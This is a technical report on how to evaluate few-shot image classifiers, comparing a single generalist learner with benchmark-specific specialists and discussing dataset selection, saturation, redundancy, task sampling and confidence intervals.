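# Testing whether a few-shot learner works across many unrelated datasets, and comparing it with training on each one

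## Few-shot tasks and the three settings in which learners are tested

Few-shot classification means sorting images into categories after seeing only a handful of labelled examples of each. An ordinary image classifier has a fixed list of categories and may need thousands of labelled photographs for each. A few-shot learner is given its categories when it is used. For example, someone supplies five labelled pictures of each of five bird species, and the learner has to sort further pictures among those species. Few-shot learning is useful wherever labels are scarce. Guo, Codella and colleagues (2019), in *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, give the examples of rare skin diseases and aircraft wreckage in satellite photographs, for which a large labelled collection may not exist.

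Such a learner can be either a specialist, trained on other categories from the same field (other birds, say), or a generalist, a single model used unchanged on birds, X-rays and paintings. The generalist is more convenient, because each field's specialist needs its own sizeable labelled collection. Whether the generalist is less accurate is an empirical question that is rather awkward to test.

### The few-shot task

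*Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) set out the form of test that most later work has followed. A task, or episode, is one small classification problem. The evaluator picks N classes from a dataset and draws k images from each. These N × k images are the support set, and the learner sees their labels. The evaluator then draws other images from the same N classes to form the query set, and the learner must assign each to one of the N classes without seeing its label. N is the "way" of the task and k is the "shot". A 5-way 1-shot task has five support images and a 5-way 5-shot task has twenty-five. Random guessing scores 1/N, or 20%, on both.

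Evaluators must also decide whether the learner may use the query images as a group. Guo and colleagues include one "transductive" method, which adjusts the network using statistics of the unlabelled query images. *When Semantics Saturate or Emerge* (2026), which uses the same four datasets with 15 query images per class, forbids adapting to the query images. This rule is more realistic for most purposes, because a user with a single photograph to identify cannot supply 74 others.

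### The nearest-centroid classifier

A very simple learner does well at such tasks. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, start from a backbone, a neural network that turns each image x into a list of numbers f(x), its feature vector. In a good backbone, images of the same class land near one another. On top of the backbone sits a rule with no trainable weights of its own. For each class k, it averages the feature vectors of the support images S_k that carry that label:

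$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in S_k} f(x_i)$$

The average c_k is the centroid, or prototype, of the class. A query image goes to the class whose centroid is nearest. The same distances also yield a probability for each class. Write d_k for the distance from the query's feature vector to the centroid of class k; in an N-way task, the probability of class k is then

$$P_k = \frac{e^{-d_k}}{e^{-d_1} + e^{-d_2} + \dots + e^{-d_N}}$$

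Snell and colleagues use the squared Euclidean distance, which clearly outperformed the cosine distance in their experiments. The cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors. However, Hu, Li and colleagues (2022) use it in *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning*. A published evaluation should state which distance was used, because the choice is part of the learner.

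To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose that the backbone produces only two numbers per image (the one Snell and colleagues used on photographs produces 1,600) and that the task is 2-way 2-shot, herons against storks. The two support herons have features (0, 1) and (2, 1), so their centroid is (1, 1). The two support storks have features (2, 2) and (2, 4), so their centroid is (2, 3). The learner must then classify four query images.

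| True class | Features | Squared distance to heron centroid | Squared distance to stork centroid | Probability of heron | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 0.73 | Heron |
| Heron | (0, 2) | 2 | 5 | 0.95 | Heron |
| Stork | (3, 3) | 8 | 1 | 0.001 | Stork |
| Stork | (2, 1) | 1 | 4 | 0.95 | Heron (wrong) |

For the first query, the probability of heron is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻²), which is 0.73. Three of the four predictions are right, so accuracy on this task is 75%. The border between the two classes is the line of points equally far from both centroids, which for features (a, b) is 2a + 4b = 11. Snell and colleagues prove that with squared Euclidean distance the rule is always a linear classifier in the features, because the only quadratic term, f(x)·f(x), is the same for every class and cancels. Any nonlinear distinction therefore has to come from the backbone.

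Replacing one support image can change the accuracy even though the learner stays the same. If the evaluator had drawn a stork at (2, 0) instead of the one at (2, 4), the stork centroid would be (2, 1), all four predictions would be right and accuracy would be 100%. Accuracy on real tasks also varies with the images drawn. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly drew 1-shot tasks from EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, and adapted one pre-trained model to each. The 95% interval for accuracy on a single task ran from below 50% to above 80%. A score on one task, or on three, is therefore nearly useless for ranking learners, so evaluators report the mean over many. Snell and colleagues averaged over 600 tasks on photographs; *When Semantics Saturate or Emerge* uses 800 tasks at one shot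 and 400 at five.

### Three stages at which a learner can see data

A learner has usually seen a great deal of data before its first test task. Hu and colleagues divide its training into three stages.

Pre-training comes first and produces the backbone from large general datasets. The data need no category labels. DINO, one of the methods that Hu and colleagues try, trains a network to give consistent outputs for different crops of the same image, and CLIP trains one to match images with their captions. Although pre-training does not involve few-shot tasks, an evaluator can apply the nearest-centroid rule to the backbone's features without further training and have a working learner, called the frozen-feature baseline. *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (Woerner, Oh and Baumgartner, 2026) reports that on 5-way 5-shot tasks this baseline got 97.6% on miniImageNet, a set of photographs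 of everyday objects and animals, but 25.0% on chest X-rays, where guessing would get 20%. An accuracy figure for a few-shot learner therefore means very little without the name of the dataset.

Meta-training trains the learner on simulated tasks. For each task, the training program draws some classes from a pool of labelled data, draws a support set and a query set from those classes, has the learner classify the query images, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Hu and colleagues repeat this 200,000 times, drawing a new task each time. Vinyals and colleagues justified the method by the principle that training conditions should match test conditions. The match need not be exact. Snell and colleagues got better results on 5-way test tasks by training on harder 20-way and 30-way tasks.

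In fine-tuning, the learner updates the network's weights on the few images in a test task's support set before it classifies the query set. It starts each new task from the original weights. Hu and colleagues use a few update steps on randomly altered copies of the support images. These updates add computing time to every task.

"Fine-tuning" also has a looser meaning, which causes confusion. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses it for training a new output layer on the support set while the backbone stays fixed. This report uses the stricter sense, which excludes that method because the backbone's weights don't change. The nearest-centroid rule likewise computes something new from each support set without being called fine-tuning.

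### How a benchmark divides its classes

In ordinary machine learning, the training set and the test set contain different images of the same classes. A few-shot benchmark must divide the classes themselves, so that the learner is tested only on classes that were not in its training data. The classes are usually divided into training classes for meta-training, validation classes for decisions such as when to stop training, and test classes for the test tasks. Chen and colleagues, like many others, call the training classes "base" and the test classes "novel". MiniImageNet has 100 classes with 600 images each, and the standard split is 64 classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. Chen and colleagues split CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, into 100, 50 and 50 classes.

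Training and test classes can be disjoint but still closely related. If a random split puts one breed of terrier among the training classes and another among the test classes, training on the first helps the learner recognize the second. Vinyals and colleagues tested how much this matters on ImageNet, the large photograph collection from which miniImageNet comes. They held out 118 classes, first at random and then by removing every breed of dog. Each time, they trained a standard classifier on the remaining classes and used its features for 5-way 1-shot tasks on the held-out ones. Accuracy was 87.6% on the random classes and 59.8% on the dogs. Part of that gap must come from the dogs' resemblance to one another, which makes them hard to tell apart whatever the training. The lack of related training classes is a plausible cause of the rest. To keep related classes apart, the later *Meta-Dataset*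 (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark built from ten existing datasets, splits ImageNet along its tree of concepts, so that all the validation classes are carnivores and all the test classes are devices. It also keeps two of the ten datasets out of training.

### The three settings

Holding out a whole dataset is a harder test than holding out some of its classes, and the field's terms for its test settings reflect this difference. *Context-Aware Meta-Learning* (Fifty, Duan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes in-domain and cross-domain settings and adds a third, called universal. All three allow pre-training on general data but differ in the other two stages.

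| Setting | Pre-training | Meta-training | Fine-tuning on a test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | Allowed | On the training classes of the benchmark under test | Possible, usually omitted |
| Cross-domain | Allowed | Only on a different source dataset | Allowed, and common |
| Universal | Allowed | Never on the training classes of any benchmark under test | Forbidden |

The in-domain setting fits an organisation that has a large labelled collection in its field and expects new categories to appear there. For example, a museum with 100 well-documented bird species may want to know how well a learner trained on them will learn to recognise the 101st. A learner built for this setting is called a specialist. Chen and colleagues objected that the test is unrealistically easy because the old and new classes come from the same dataset.

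In the cross-domain setting, the learner has no large training set from the target domain, only a few labelled examples and some time to adapt a model to them. Guo and colleagues formally define this as a setting where the source and target images follow different distributions and share no classes. Their definition doesn't specify how to adapt the model, but fine-tuning became the usual choice because it worked. When they meta-trained learners on miniImageNet-style photographs and tested them on crop diseases, satellite images, skin lesions and chest X-rays, simple fine-tuning beat every meta-learning method they tested, by 12.8% in average accuracy. Those networks date from 2019, but Luo and colleagues later tested current pre-trained models on ten datasets and found that many elaborate adaptation methods had a negligible practical advantage over plain fine-tuning of all the weights.

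The universal setting suits a public service, whose users bring unforeseen tasks with a few examples each and expect an answer at once. The service has no time to fine-tune and can't meta-train on the right field in advance, so one fixed learner is tested on every benchmark. The learner may still be allowed to fit a small classifier on top of frozen features. Fifty and colleagues do this in one baseline, fitting a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) to each support set.

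The universal setting does not specify how different the test data must be from the training data. A generalist may well have been trained on similar data, and for some benchmarks it will have been. Fifty and colleagues train theirs on few-shot tasks from ImageNet and three other datasets, which they call "pre-training" although it is meta-training by the definition above. One of their test benchmarks, MiniImageNet, takes all its classes from ImageNet. A learner that had no meta-training on a benchmark's training set may therefore still have been trained on the benchmark's classes.

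Usage is also inconsistent elsewhere. Woerner and colleagues complain that papers use "universal" and "cross-domain" in conflicting senses. They use "practical universality" more broadly, for a learner that can handle new kinds of input and new numbers of classes as well as new images, and they tested their own image-trained learner on film reviews and music. They also call miniImageNet "in-domain" for a learner that never trained on miniImageNet's training split, because the dataset's images resemble the learner's training data. Readers who see "in-domain" in a results table should therefore check whether the learner trained on that dataset's training split or only on similar data.

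Fifty and colleagues took the idea for the universal setting from language models. A system like ChatGPT can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. In-domain image learners at the time were fast but did poorly outside their field. Cross-domain learners could adapt to a wide range of fields but needed fine-tuning, and Fifty and colleagues judged the delay and memory use untenable if every user query required it. Their paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024, proposed both the setting and a learner designed for it.

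This one learner matched or beat benchmark-specific training on 8 of 11 benchmarks, with no meta-training on the benchmarks' training sets and no fine-tuning. The benchmark-specific models, or specialists, were copies of P>M>F, the pipeline of Hu and colleagues. Each was meta-trained on one benchmark's training classes and tested on the same test data as the generalist. The learner no longer leads among generalists, because the one built by Woerner and colleagues scored higher on all thirteen image datasets they tried, with the same backbone and training data. But they ran no specialists, so their results don't change the original comparison. Fifty and colleagues describe the outcome of that comparison as "exceeds or matches" in the abstract and "performs competitively" in the results section, and neither phrase specifies how large a shortfall would still count as a match.

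## Choosing datasets that differ from one another

A count such as 8 of 11 depends on which 11 benchmarks the evaluator picked. Nobody can draw datasets at random from all the image collections a general learner might be used on, because no list of them exists. The evaluator has to choose a few, and readers have to judge whether those few represent the rest. Lists of benchmarks often contain fewer useful tests than their length suggests, because some include the same data twice under different names, and some include datasets on which every reasonable learner gets about the same score.

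The evaluator should start with a long list of candidate datasets, remove near-duplicates, then remove datasets that are too easy or badly labelled, and check that the rest differ in several distinct ways. Some of the images should also be of a kind unlikely to appear in web-scale training data. The evaluator should finish choosing the datasets before anyone runs the learners being compared.

### From forty candidates to ten

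Luo and colleagues followed most of these steps to build FewTrans, the ten datasets on which they compared fine-tuning methods. They began with more than 40 candidates from Meta-Dataset, VTAB (an older transfer benchmark), and papers on adapting models like CLIP, then applied four filters.

| Filter | What it removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Class names | Datasets from VTAB and Meta-Dataset whose classes have only numbers or abstract codes | CLIP and similar models need words to match with the images |
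| Redundancy | CIFAR-10, for example (CIFAR-100 stayed) | One dataset is enough for each overlapping domain |
| Saturation | Oxford Pets, Food101 and Caltech101, among others | Current pre-trained models already score near the maximum |
| Data quality | Stanford Cars, most notably | Many wrong labels and outliers |

The ten remaining datasets are ImageNet-Sketch (sketches of the ImageNet classes), DTD (textures), CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs of objects and animals), VGG Flowers, UCF-101 (human actions in single video frames), EuroSAT (satellite images), Quick Draw (doodles), Fungi, Plant Disease and Aircraft.

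The filter on class names matters only for a learner that uses them. A nearest-centroid classifier doesn't, so someone testing image-only learners can skip this step and keep more datasets. Luo and colleagues also applied the filter rather loosely, keeping Aircraft even though they describe its class names, such as 707-320, as abstract strings.

Filtering out redundant datasets matters in any evaluation, because similar datasets can count the same strength or weakness more than once. *Few-shot Classification as Multi-instance Verification* (Xu, Frank and Holmes, 2025) includes both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 among its 17 datasets. The paper compares its own method, which adapts a pre-trained network to a support set without changing the backbone, with TSA, an established method that adds small trainable modules inside the backbone. With a standard backbone pre-trained on labelled images, the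 new method was ahead on 14 datasets and behind on three, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where it trailed by 5.0 and 5.1 points. One weakness, perhaps with tiny images, was probably counted twice. Redundancy also helped the new method, which won on both collections of handwritten characters, MNIST and Omniglot.

Datasets can also share individual images. When Triantafillou and colleagues assembled Meta-Dataset, they removed 43 images from ImageNet that were also in CUB, the bird collection, and another 378 that were also in Caltech-101 or Caltech-256. Otherwise, a learner trained on ImageNet and then tested on birds would be tested on a few images it had trained on.

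FewTrans does not filter datasets by number of classes, but a comparison with specialists needs such a filter because each dataset has to supply classes for both meta-training and testing. ChestX, a collection of chest X-rays, has at most seven classes in the version that Xu and colleagues use. If five are used for 5-way test tasks, only two remain for training a specialist. Even reserving all seven for testing allows only 21 different sets of five.

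### When scores stop separating learners

A dataset is saturated when scores on it are too high to show differences between learners. Luo and colleagues introduced their saturation filter because of a suite of 11 datasets that researchers commonly use to test adaptations of CLIP. The suite consists of ImageNet, Caltech101, Food101, DTD, EuroSAT, Aircraft, Flowers, Oxford Pets, Stanford Cars, UCF-101 and SUN397, a collection of scenes. On five of the 11, recent methods exceed 90% with a few examples, although some of the datasets have more than 100 classes.

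Whether a dataset is saturated depends on the models being tested. Food101 failed the FewTrans filter, yet the better of the two methods that Xu and colleagues compared reached only 69.5% on it with their ImageNet-trained backbone, in tasks that averaged 28 classes. Flowers passed the filter, but it is now close to useless for comparing the best models. In Luo and colleagues' own results after fine-tuning, DINOv2-base, a successor to DINO, scored 99.9% on Flowers, and two other models scored 99.6%. An old ResNet-50 scored 84.1%, so Flowers can still be used to compare old backbones with new ones.

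A dataset can fail to separate models even when their scores leave plenty of room for improvement. On EuroSAT, nine of the ten models in the same comparison scored between 86.4% and 89.1%, and none scored much higher. DINOv2-base had the best average over the ten datasets, but on EuroSAT it did no better than a model whose average was almost eight points lower. An evaluator should therefore check how far apart a varied group of models scores on a dataset, relative to the uncertainty of each score, as well as how high the scores are.

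A saturated dataset wastes effort when the aim is to rank learners, but it misleads when the aim is to find out whether a generalist matches specialists, because two learners near 100% will always seem to match. Fifty and colleagues included four benchmarks (miniImageNet, tiered-ImageNet, CUB and meta-iNat) on which the specialist scored above 96% in 5-way 5-shot tasks. All four are among the eight on which they claim that the generalist matched or beat the specialist, and its lead on these four ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 points. The frozen-feature baseline also came within 2.4 points of the specialist on each of the four and was 0.1 points ahead on CUB, so almost any learner with a strong backbone would have come close.

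Very hard datasets also shrink the differences between methods, because scores stay close to chance. On ChestX, where guessing gets 20%, the same generalist scored 21.5% at one shot and the specialist 27.0%. The specialist gained 7.0 points over guessing and the generalist only 1.5, so the generalist lacked most of what the specialist had learned about X-rays. Yet the gap between them was only 5.5 points, compared with the 13.5 points by which the generalist lost on CIFAR-fs, a benchmark made from CIFAR-100.

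Wrong labels do more damage in few-shot tests than in ordinary ones. If 5% of a dataset's labels are wrong at random, errors among the query images limit even a perfect learner to about 95% accuracy. Errors in the support set do more harm, because in a 1-shot task a single wrong label misrepresents an entire class. All five support images of a 5-way 1-shot task have correct labels with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, so nearly a quarter of the tasks would contain a mislabeled one. Averaging over more tasks makes the score steadier but doesn't remove this error. Before keeping a dataset, an evaluator can estimate its error rate by checking a few hundred randomly chosen images by hand, with an expert's help if the classes are species or diseases.

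### Kinds of difference

Datasets can differ in subject (birds or galaxies), granularity (telling dogs from chairs, or one breed of dog from another), image style (photographs, drawings, paintings), resolution, and the sensor that captured the image. A suite of datasets that vary only in subject is still a narrow test. Successive suites have added these differences piecemeal, depending partly on what data were available.

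By 2019, many few-shot papers relied on Omniglot and miniImageNet. Triantafillou and colleagues argued that both were near the limit of their usefulness, since recent methods were very accurate on Omniglot and performed similarly to one another on miniImageNet when their networks were the same size. Meta-Dataset instead uses ten datasets: ImageNet, Omniglot, Aircraft, CUB, textures, Quick Draw, Fungi, Flowers, German traffic signs, and everyday objects cropped from MSCOCO photographs. Triantafillou and colleagues wanted variety in subject and granularity, but say they also chose these datasets because they were free and easy to obtain. The list contains no medical or satellite images.

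Even so, its datasets varied enough to change which method did better. With ImageNet as the only training data, the nearest-centroid learner of Snell and colleagues reached 68.8% accuracy on birds, compared with 57.3% for a baseline that trained a new classifier on each support set. On traffic signs, the learner reached 47.1% and the baseline 66.8%. Anyone who tested on only one of these datasets would have picked the worse method for the other.

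The four datasets that Guo and colleagues brought together around the same time (crop diseases, satellite images, skin lesions and chest X-rays) supplied much of what was missing. They require expert knowledge, and two of them come from sensors that are not used for everyday photographs. In *Meta Omnium*, Bohdal, Tian and colleagues added problems other than classification. Of their 21 datasets, ten are for classification, four for segmentation (marking which pixels belong to an object), three for locating body joints and other key points, and four for predicting a number such as the angle from which a camera sees an object. They kept the collection to 3.1 gigabytes, compared with 210 for Meta-Dataset, so that universities with modest computers could use it. However, only the ten classification datasets are relevant to a question about classification, and all ten come from one earlier suite,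 Meta-Album.

Xu and colleagues extended Meta-Dataset to 17 datasets. They dropped ImageNet, because off-the-shelf backbones may have trained on it, and added MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Food101 and datasets on the same four subjects as those of Guo and colleagues. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used no everyday photographs in *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning via Multi-View Collaborative Optimization with Vision-Language Models*. They complained that much of the usual CLIP suite resembles CLIP's training data, and collected seven datasets that don't, covering skin diseases, tissue samples, images of the retina, aerial and satellite scenes, defects in rolled steel, crop pests, and galaxies.

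Wang, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Decompose, Compare, and Decide*, tested multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, on 12 datasets. Six are standard: miniImageNet, UCF-101, CUB, Aircraft, a collection of dog breeds, and DomainNet, which shows the same objects in several styles. They left out DomainNet's ordinary photographs because these would have overlapped with miniImageNet. The other six are new to few-shot testing: Lego bricks, industrial parts, yoga poses, Egyptian hieroglyphs, flying insects and the Arabic sign-language alphabet.

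| Suite | Classification datasets | Medical | Satellite or aerial | Drawn, painted or written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Dataset | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Guo and colleagues | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Usual CLIP suite | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fifty and colleagues | 11 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Xu and colleagues | 17 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| FewTrans | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Wang and colleagues | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

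FewTrans is carefully filtered but has no medical images, so a hospital would learn little from it. Only the list of 17 datasets has an entry in every column, but it includes two CIFAR datasets, which are similar to each other.

Image resolution deserves more attention when choosing datasets. CIFAR-fs shows ordinary things such as animals and vehicles, which the generalist of Fifty and colleagues handles very well on other datasets, yet it lost on CIFAR-fs by 13.5 points at one shot. Fifty and colleagues attribute this to image size, which is plausible, but they did not test it. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, while their learner trained on images 224 pixels wide, which have 49 times as many pixels. A simple control would be to shrink another benchmark's images to 32 pixels wide and see whether the generalist loses a similar amount.

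Datasets also differ in the rule that defines a class, which the usual lists omit. In most datasets a class is a kind of thing. In yoga photographs every image shows a person and the class is the position of the limbs, so most of what a learner has picked up about recognising objects is irrelevant. Wang and colleagues tested Fifty and colleagues' generalist, with a larger backbone, on their own new datasets. In 5-way 1-shot tasks it scored 95.4% on flying insects but only 25.2% on yoga poses, where guessing would score 20%. A plain nearest-neighbour rule on DINOv2 features scored 52.1% on the same poses. None of the 11 benchmarks in Fifty and colleagues' study would have revealed this weakness.

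### Images that the backbone is unlikely to have seen

Wang and colleagues chose their six new datasets to be rare in web-scale training data. They supported this with a zero-shot test, in which the model sees the class names but no support images. One model they tested, Qwen3-VL, averaged 95.1% on the six standard datasets and 57.0% on the new ones. With one labelled example of each class in the prompt, its average fell to 84.9% on the standard datasets and rose to 76.9% on the new ones. On the standard datasets, the model had been answering from its earlier training, so datasets like these are a poor test of learning from examples.

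However, a low zero-shot score is weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on such images, because the model may only have failed to learn the class names. CLIP scored 39.9% on hieroglyphs from the names alone. With one example per class and no names, a nearest-neighbour rule on CLIP's image features got 80.4%, so the features distinguished the signs well enough. The zero-shot score also depends heavily on the model, so a dataset that is novel for one backbone may not be novel for another. On yoga poses, CLIP got 31.3% zero-shot, while SigLIP, a similar model, got 91.8%.

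The history of the images is better evidence. Photographs taken after the backbone's training ended can't have been in its training data, and neither can pictures from an archive that was never online. A few hundred such images in 20 or so classes, photographed or licensed for the purpose, would be enough for a useful test. The classes may still overlap with the training data, since the backbone may have seen other pictures of the same things.

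### Eleven benchmarks from eight collections

Fifty and colleagues sorted their 11 benchmarks into four categories: generic objects, fine-grained classes, "unnatural" images, and an "inter-domain" category they created, which mixes photographs and paintings within each class. For example, a query might be a photograph of a tower when the support image is a painting of one. The images come from less varied sources than the categories suggest.

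| Source collection | Benchmarks | Category | Claimed result for the generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | miniImageNet, tiered-ImageNet | Generic | Match or win on both |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-fs | Generic | Loss |
| Pascal VOC | Pascal VOC | Generic | Match or win |
| Paintings | Paintings | Unnatural | Match or win |
| Pascal VOC and Paintings again | Pascal + Paintings | Inter-domain | Match or win |
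| iNaturalist | meta-iNat, tiered meta-iNat | Fine-grained | Match or win on both |
| CUB | CUB | Fine-grained | Match or win |
| Aircraft | Aircraft | Fine-grained | Loss |
| ChestX | ChestX | Unnatural | Loss |

The 11 benchmarks come from eight collections. Two are from ImageNet, two are from iNaturalist (a large collection of wildlife photographs), and three are from two collections, Pascal VOC and Paintings. The generalist did well on every collection that supplied more than one benchmark, and its three losses were on collections that each supplied one. Counting each collection once lowers its result from 8 of 11 (73%) to 5 of 8 (63%).

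The average difference changes more than the count. Over the 11 benchmarks, the generalist's one-shot accuracy averages 1.3 points below the specialists'. If the two ImageNet benchmarks count as one, the two iNaturalist benchmarks count as one, and the mixture of Pascal and Paintings is excluded, the gap grows to 2.8 points.

Counting benchmarks also makes it easy to skew the result by accident, in either direction. Adding three more splits of ImageNet would probably have produced 11 successes out of 14. Researchers have also made more than one few-shot benchmark from CIFAR-100, and including a second would probably have added a fourth failure.

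Benchmarks from one collection can still test different things. The "tiered" versions put whole groups of related classes on one side of the split, so the specialist trains on classes less like those in the test. On meta-iNat the generalist and the specialist tied at 91.2% at one shot. On tiered meta-iNat the specialist fell to 74.8% and the generalist only to 81.9%. Comparing the two benchmarks shows that a specialist's advantage depends on how closely its training classes resemble the test classes, which neither benchmark could show alone. Pascal + Paintings also tests something that its two parts don't. An evaluator should report such benchmarks separately but count each collection only once in any total.

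### Fixing the list before seeing the results

Filtering datasets by accuracy can decide the outcome of a comparison. Fifty and colleagues' list includes four benchmarks on which the specialist exceeded 96% at five shots. Without those four, the generalist would match or beat the specialist on 4 of the remaining 7 benchmarks. On those four alone, it would do so on all 4. An evaluator could reasonably justify either list, because the four are established benchmarks and the other seven avoid saturation.

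Whether to include saturated datasets depends on what the evaluation is for. They don't help show which of two learners is better, so an evaluation with that purpose should drop them. Someone deciding whether to train a specialist has a reason to keep them. If a generalist identifies flowers with 99% accuracy, a flower specialist is unnecessary, and many real problems may be that easy. Removing every easy dataset would therefore make specialists look necessary more often than they are. A reasonable compromise is to report saturated datasets separately and leave them out of the count of matches.

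The model used for filtering also affects which datasets remain. Filtering on the generalist's own scores removes the datasets it does well on and leaves those it fails on. Wang and colleagues filtered on low zero-shot accuracy, which selects datasets where pre-trained knowledge is weak. They also required a clear gain from zero-shot to a simple one-shot baseline, so it is hard to treat the gain on the new datasets as a discovery, although one of their three models, InternVL3, showed no such gain on average. It is safer to filter with a third model that takes no part in the comparison, using a cut-off that the evaluator sets in advance.

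People who propose a learner often choose its test data too. Wang and colleagues did, and so did Chen, Zhang and colleagues, whose method beat all its rivals on their new suite. Fifty and colleagues created the Pascal + Paintings benchmark themselves. None of these papers shows any sign of bad faith, and someone has to create new datasets. But a researcher who tries a learner on 15 datasets and publishes only the ten most interesting results may unintentionally bias the overall result, and readers cannot tell. Luo and colleagues had less at stake because they were not promoting a learner of their own.

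The evaluator should write down the list of datasets, the class splits, and the filters and their cut-offs before running either the generalist or the specialists, preferably in a dated public document. If a dataset turns out to have corrupted files or thousands of wrong labels after the results are in, the evaluator can still remove it, provided that the reason is unrelated to which method did better, and should publish the results with and without it.

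A fixed list also becomes outdated. Triantafillou and colleagues already considered miniImageNet nearly exhausted in 2019, but it was still among the 11 benchmarks four years later, when the frozen-feature baseline scored 96.0% on it at five shots. Revising the list between studies, but not during one, solves this. Fixing the list is also less effective with famous datasets, because researchers already know roughly how each kind of model performs on Aircraft or CUB. Only datasets without published results fully prevent such knowledge from influencing the selection, which is another reason to collect some new images.

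## Sampling tasks and measuring uncertainty within a dataset

After choosing the datasets, the evaluator has to decide how many classes and images go into a task, how many tasks to draw from each dataset, and how to state the uncertainty of the average score. Papers differ on all three, so two scores with the same ± figure may not be equally certain.

### Fixed and variable tasks

Fifty and colleagues use only two kinds of task, 5-way 1-shot and 5-way 5-shot. Because these sizes are fixed, guessing always scores 20%, and readers can compare the results with the many older papers that use the same sizes. But each score measures accuracy at only one size, and real problems vary. A mushroom collector may want to tell eight species apart, with ten pictures of some and one of others, and a 5-way 5-shot score is a poor guide to how accurate the learner will be there. Fifty and colleagues also trained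 their learner on tasks of these two sizes, so their results don't show how well it handles any other.

Meta-Dataset varies the size instead. To build a task, the program of Triantafillou and colleagues works through four steps:

1. It picks the number of classes at random, from 5 up to 50, or up to as many as the dataset has.
2. It sets aside up to ten query images per class, the same number for every class.
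3. It picks the size of the support set at random, with at most 100 images from any class and 500 in total.
4. It divides the support set among the classes roughly in proportion to their sizes in the full dataset, with some random noise and at least one image each.

The support set is unbalanced, as it often would be in real use, but every class has the same number of query examples, so rare and common classes count equally in the score. For ImageNet, the sampling program picks a branch of the concept tree and takes the classes below it, so some tasks are much more fine-grained than others.

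Luo and colleagues objected that Meta-Dataset's tasks can average 20 or more support images per class, which is too many for few-shot learning. Their FewTrans benchmark keeps the class imbalance but samples tasks with 2 to 15 classes and at most 10 support images per class.

When tasks vary, a learner's score is an average over the mixture of tasks the evaluator chose, and that mixture can affect which learner wins. Triantafillou and colleagues broke their results down by the number of support images. The nearest-centroid learner did better than most with very few images but soon stopped improving, while the baseline that trains a new classifier on each support set gained more from extra images. A sampler that draws larger support sets will therefore favour the baseline. Triantafillou and colleagues recommend publishing plots of accuracy against way and shot alongside the main table, so that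 readers can look up the range that matters to them.

Varying the number of classes per task also changes the accuracy expected from guessing. In FewTrans, this is 50% on a 2-way task and 6.7% on a 15-way task, and it averages 16.6% if all task sizes are equally common. EuroSAT has only six classes available for these tasks, so its tasks are smaller and guessing would average about 29%. A score of 70% is therefore less impressive on EuroSAT than on Fungi.

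Tasks of a fixed size are the better main test for comparing a generalist with specialists, because a gap of, say, three points then applies to one well-defined problem. A second run on tasks of varying size, perhaps with FewTrans's limits, would show whether the result holds for other sizes.

### How many tasks to draw

Suppose that a learner's accuracy on T independent tasks has mean Ā and standard deviation s, where s measures how much accuracy varies from task to task. The standard error of the mean is s/√T, and the usual 95% interval is

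$$\bar{A} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{T}}$$

On the 1-shot EuroSAT tasks described earlier, a single score could fall below 50% or above 80%, which implies an s of about 8 points. Luo and colleagues complain that papers on adapting pre-trained models usually report the average of one to three tasks. With three EuroSAT tasks, the standard error is 4.6 points and the interval is ±9 points, even if s is known exactly. When Luo and colleagues compared eight ways of adapting CLIP's image encoder, leaving aside the simplest method, the averages all fell between 81.0% and 82.3%. These differences are small enough that testing on three tasks per dataset could have put the methods in almost any order.

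The table shows how the uncertainty shrinks when s is 10 points, a typical value.

| Tasks | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8 | ±11.3 |
| 50 | 1.4 | ±2.8 |
| 600 | 0.41 | ±0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | ±0.20 |

Testing on 10,000 tasks instead of 600 takes 17 times as much computing and makes the interval four times narrower. The extra computing is small for a learner with a frozen backbone, because the evaluator can compute each image's features once and reuse them. Fine-tuning is much slower. Luo and colleagues needed 13.3 hours on one GPU to fine-tune a whole network on 600 tasks, so 10,000 would take about nine days.

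Variable tasks need larger samples because they differ more in difficulty. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on 600 variable tasks from Aircraft and report an interval of ±1.3 points. *Oops, I Sampled It Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports ±0.85 points for CLIP fine-tuned on 600 Aircraft tasks that were all 5-way 5-shot. These intervals imply values of s of 16 and 11 points. The two teams used different class splits, which may explain some of the gap, but at those values variable tasks would need 2.3 times as many draws for the same precision.

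### What the ± figure means

FewTrans reports 95% confidence intervals over 600 tasks. Fifty and colleagues label their ± figures as standard errors over 10,000 tasks. A reader would have to multiply these standard errors by 1.96 to compare them with the FewTrans intervals.

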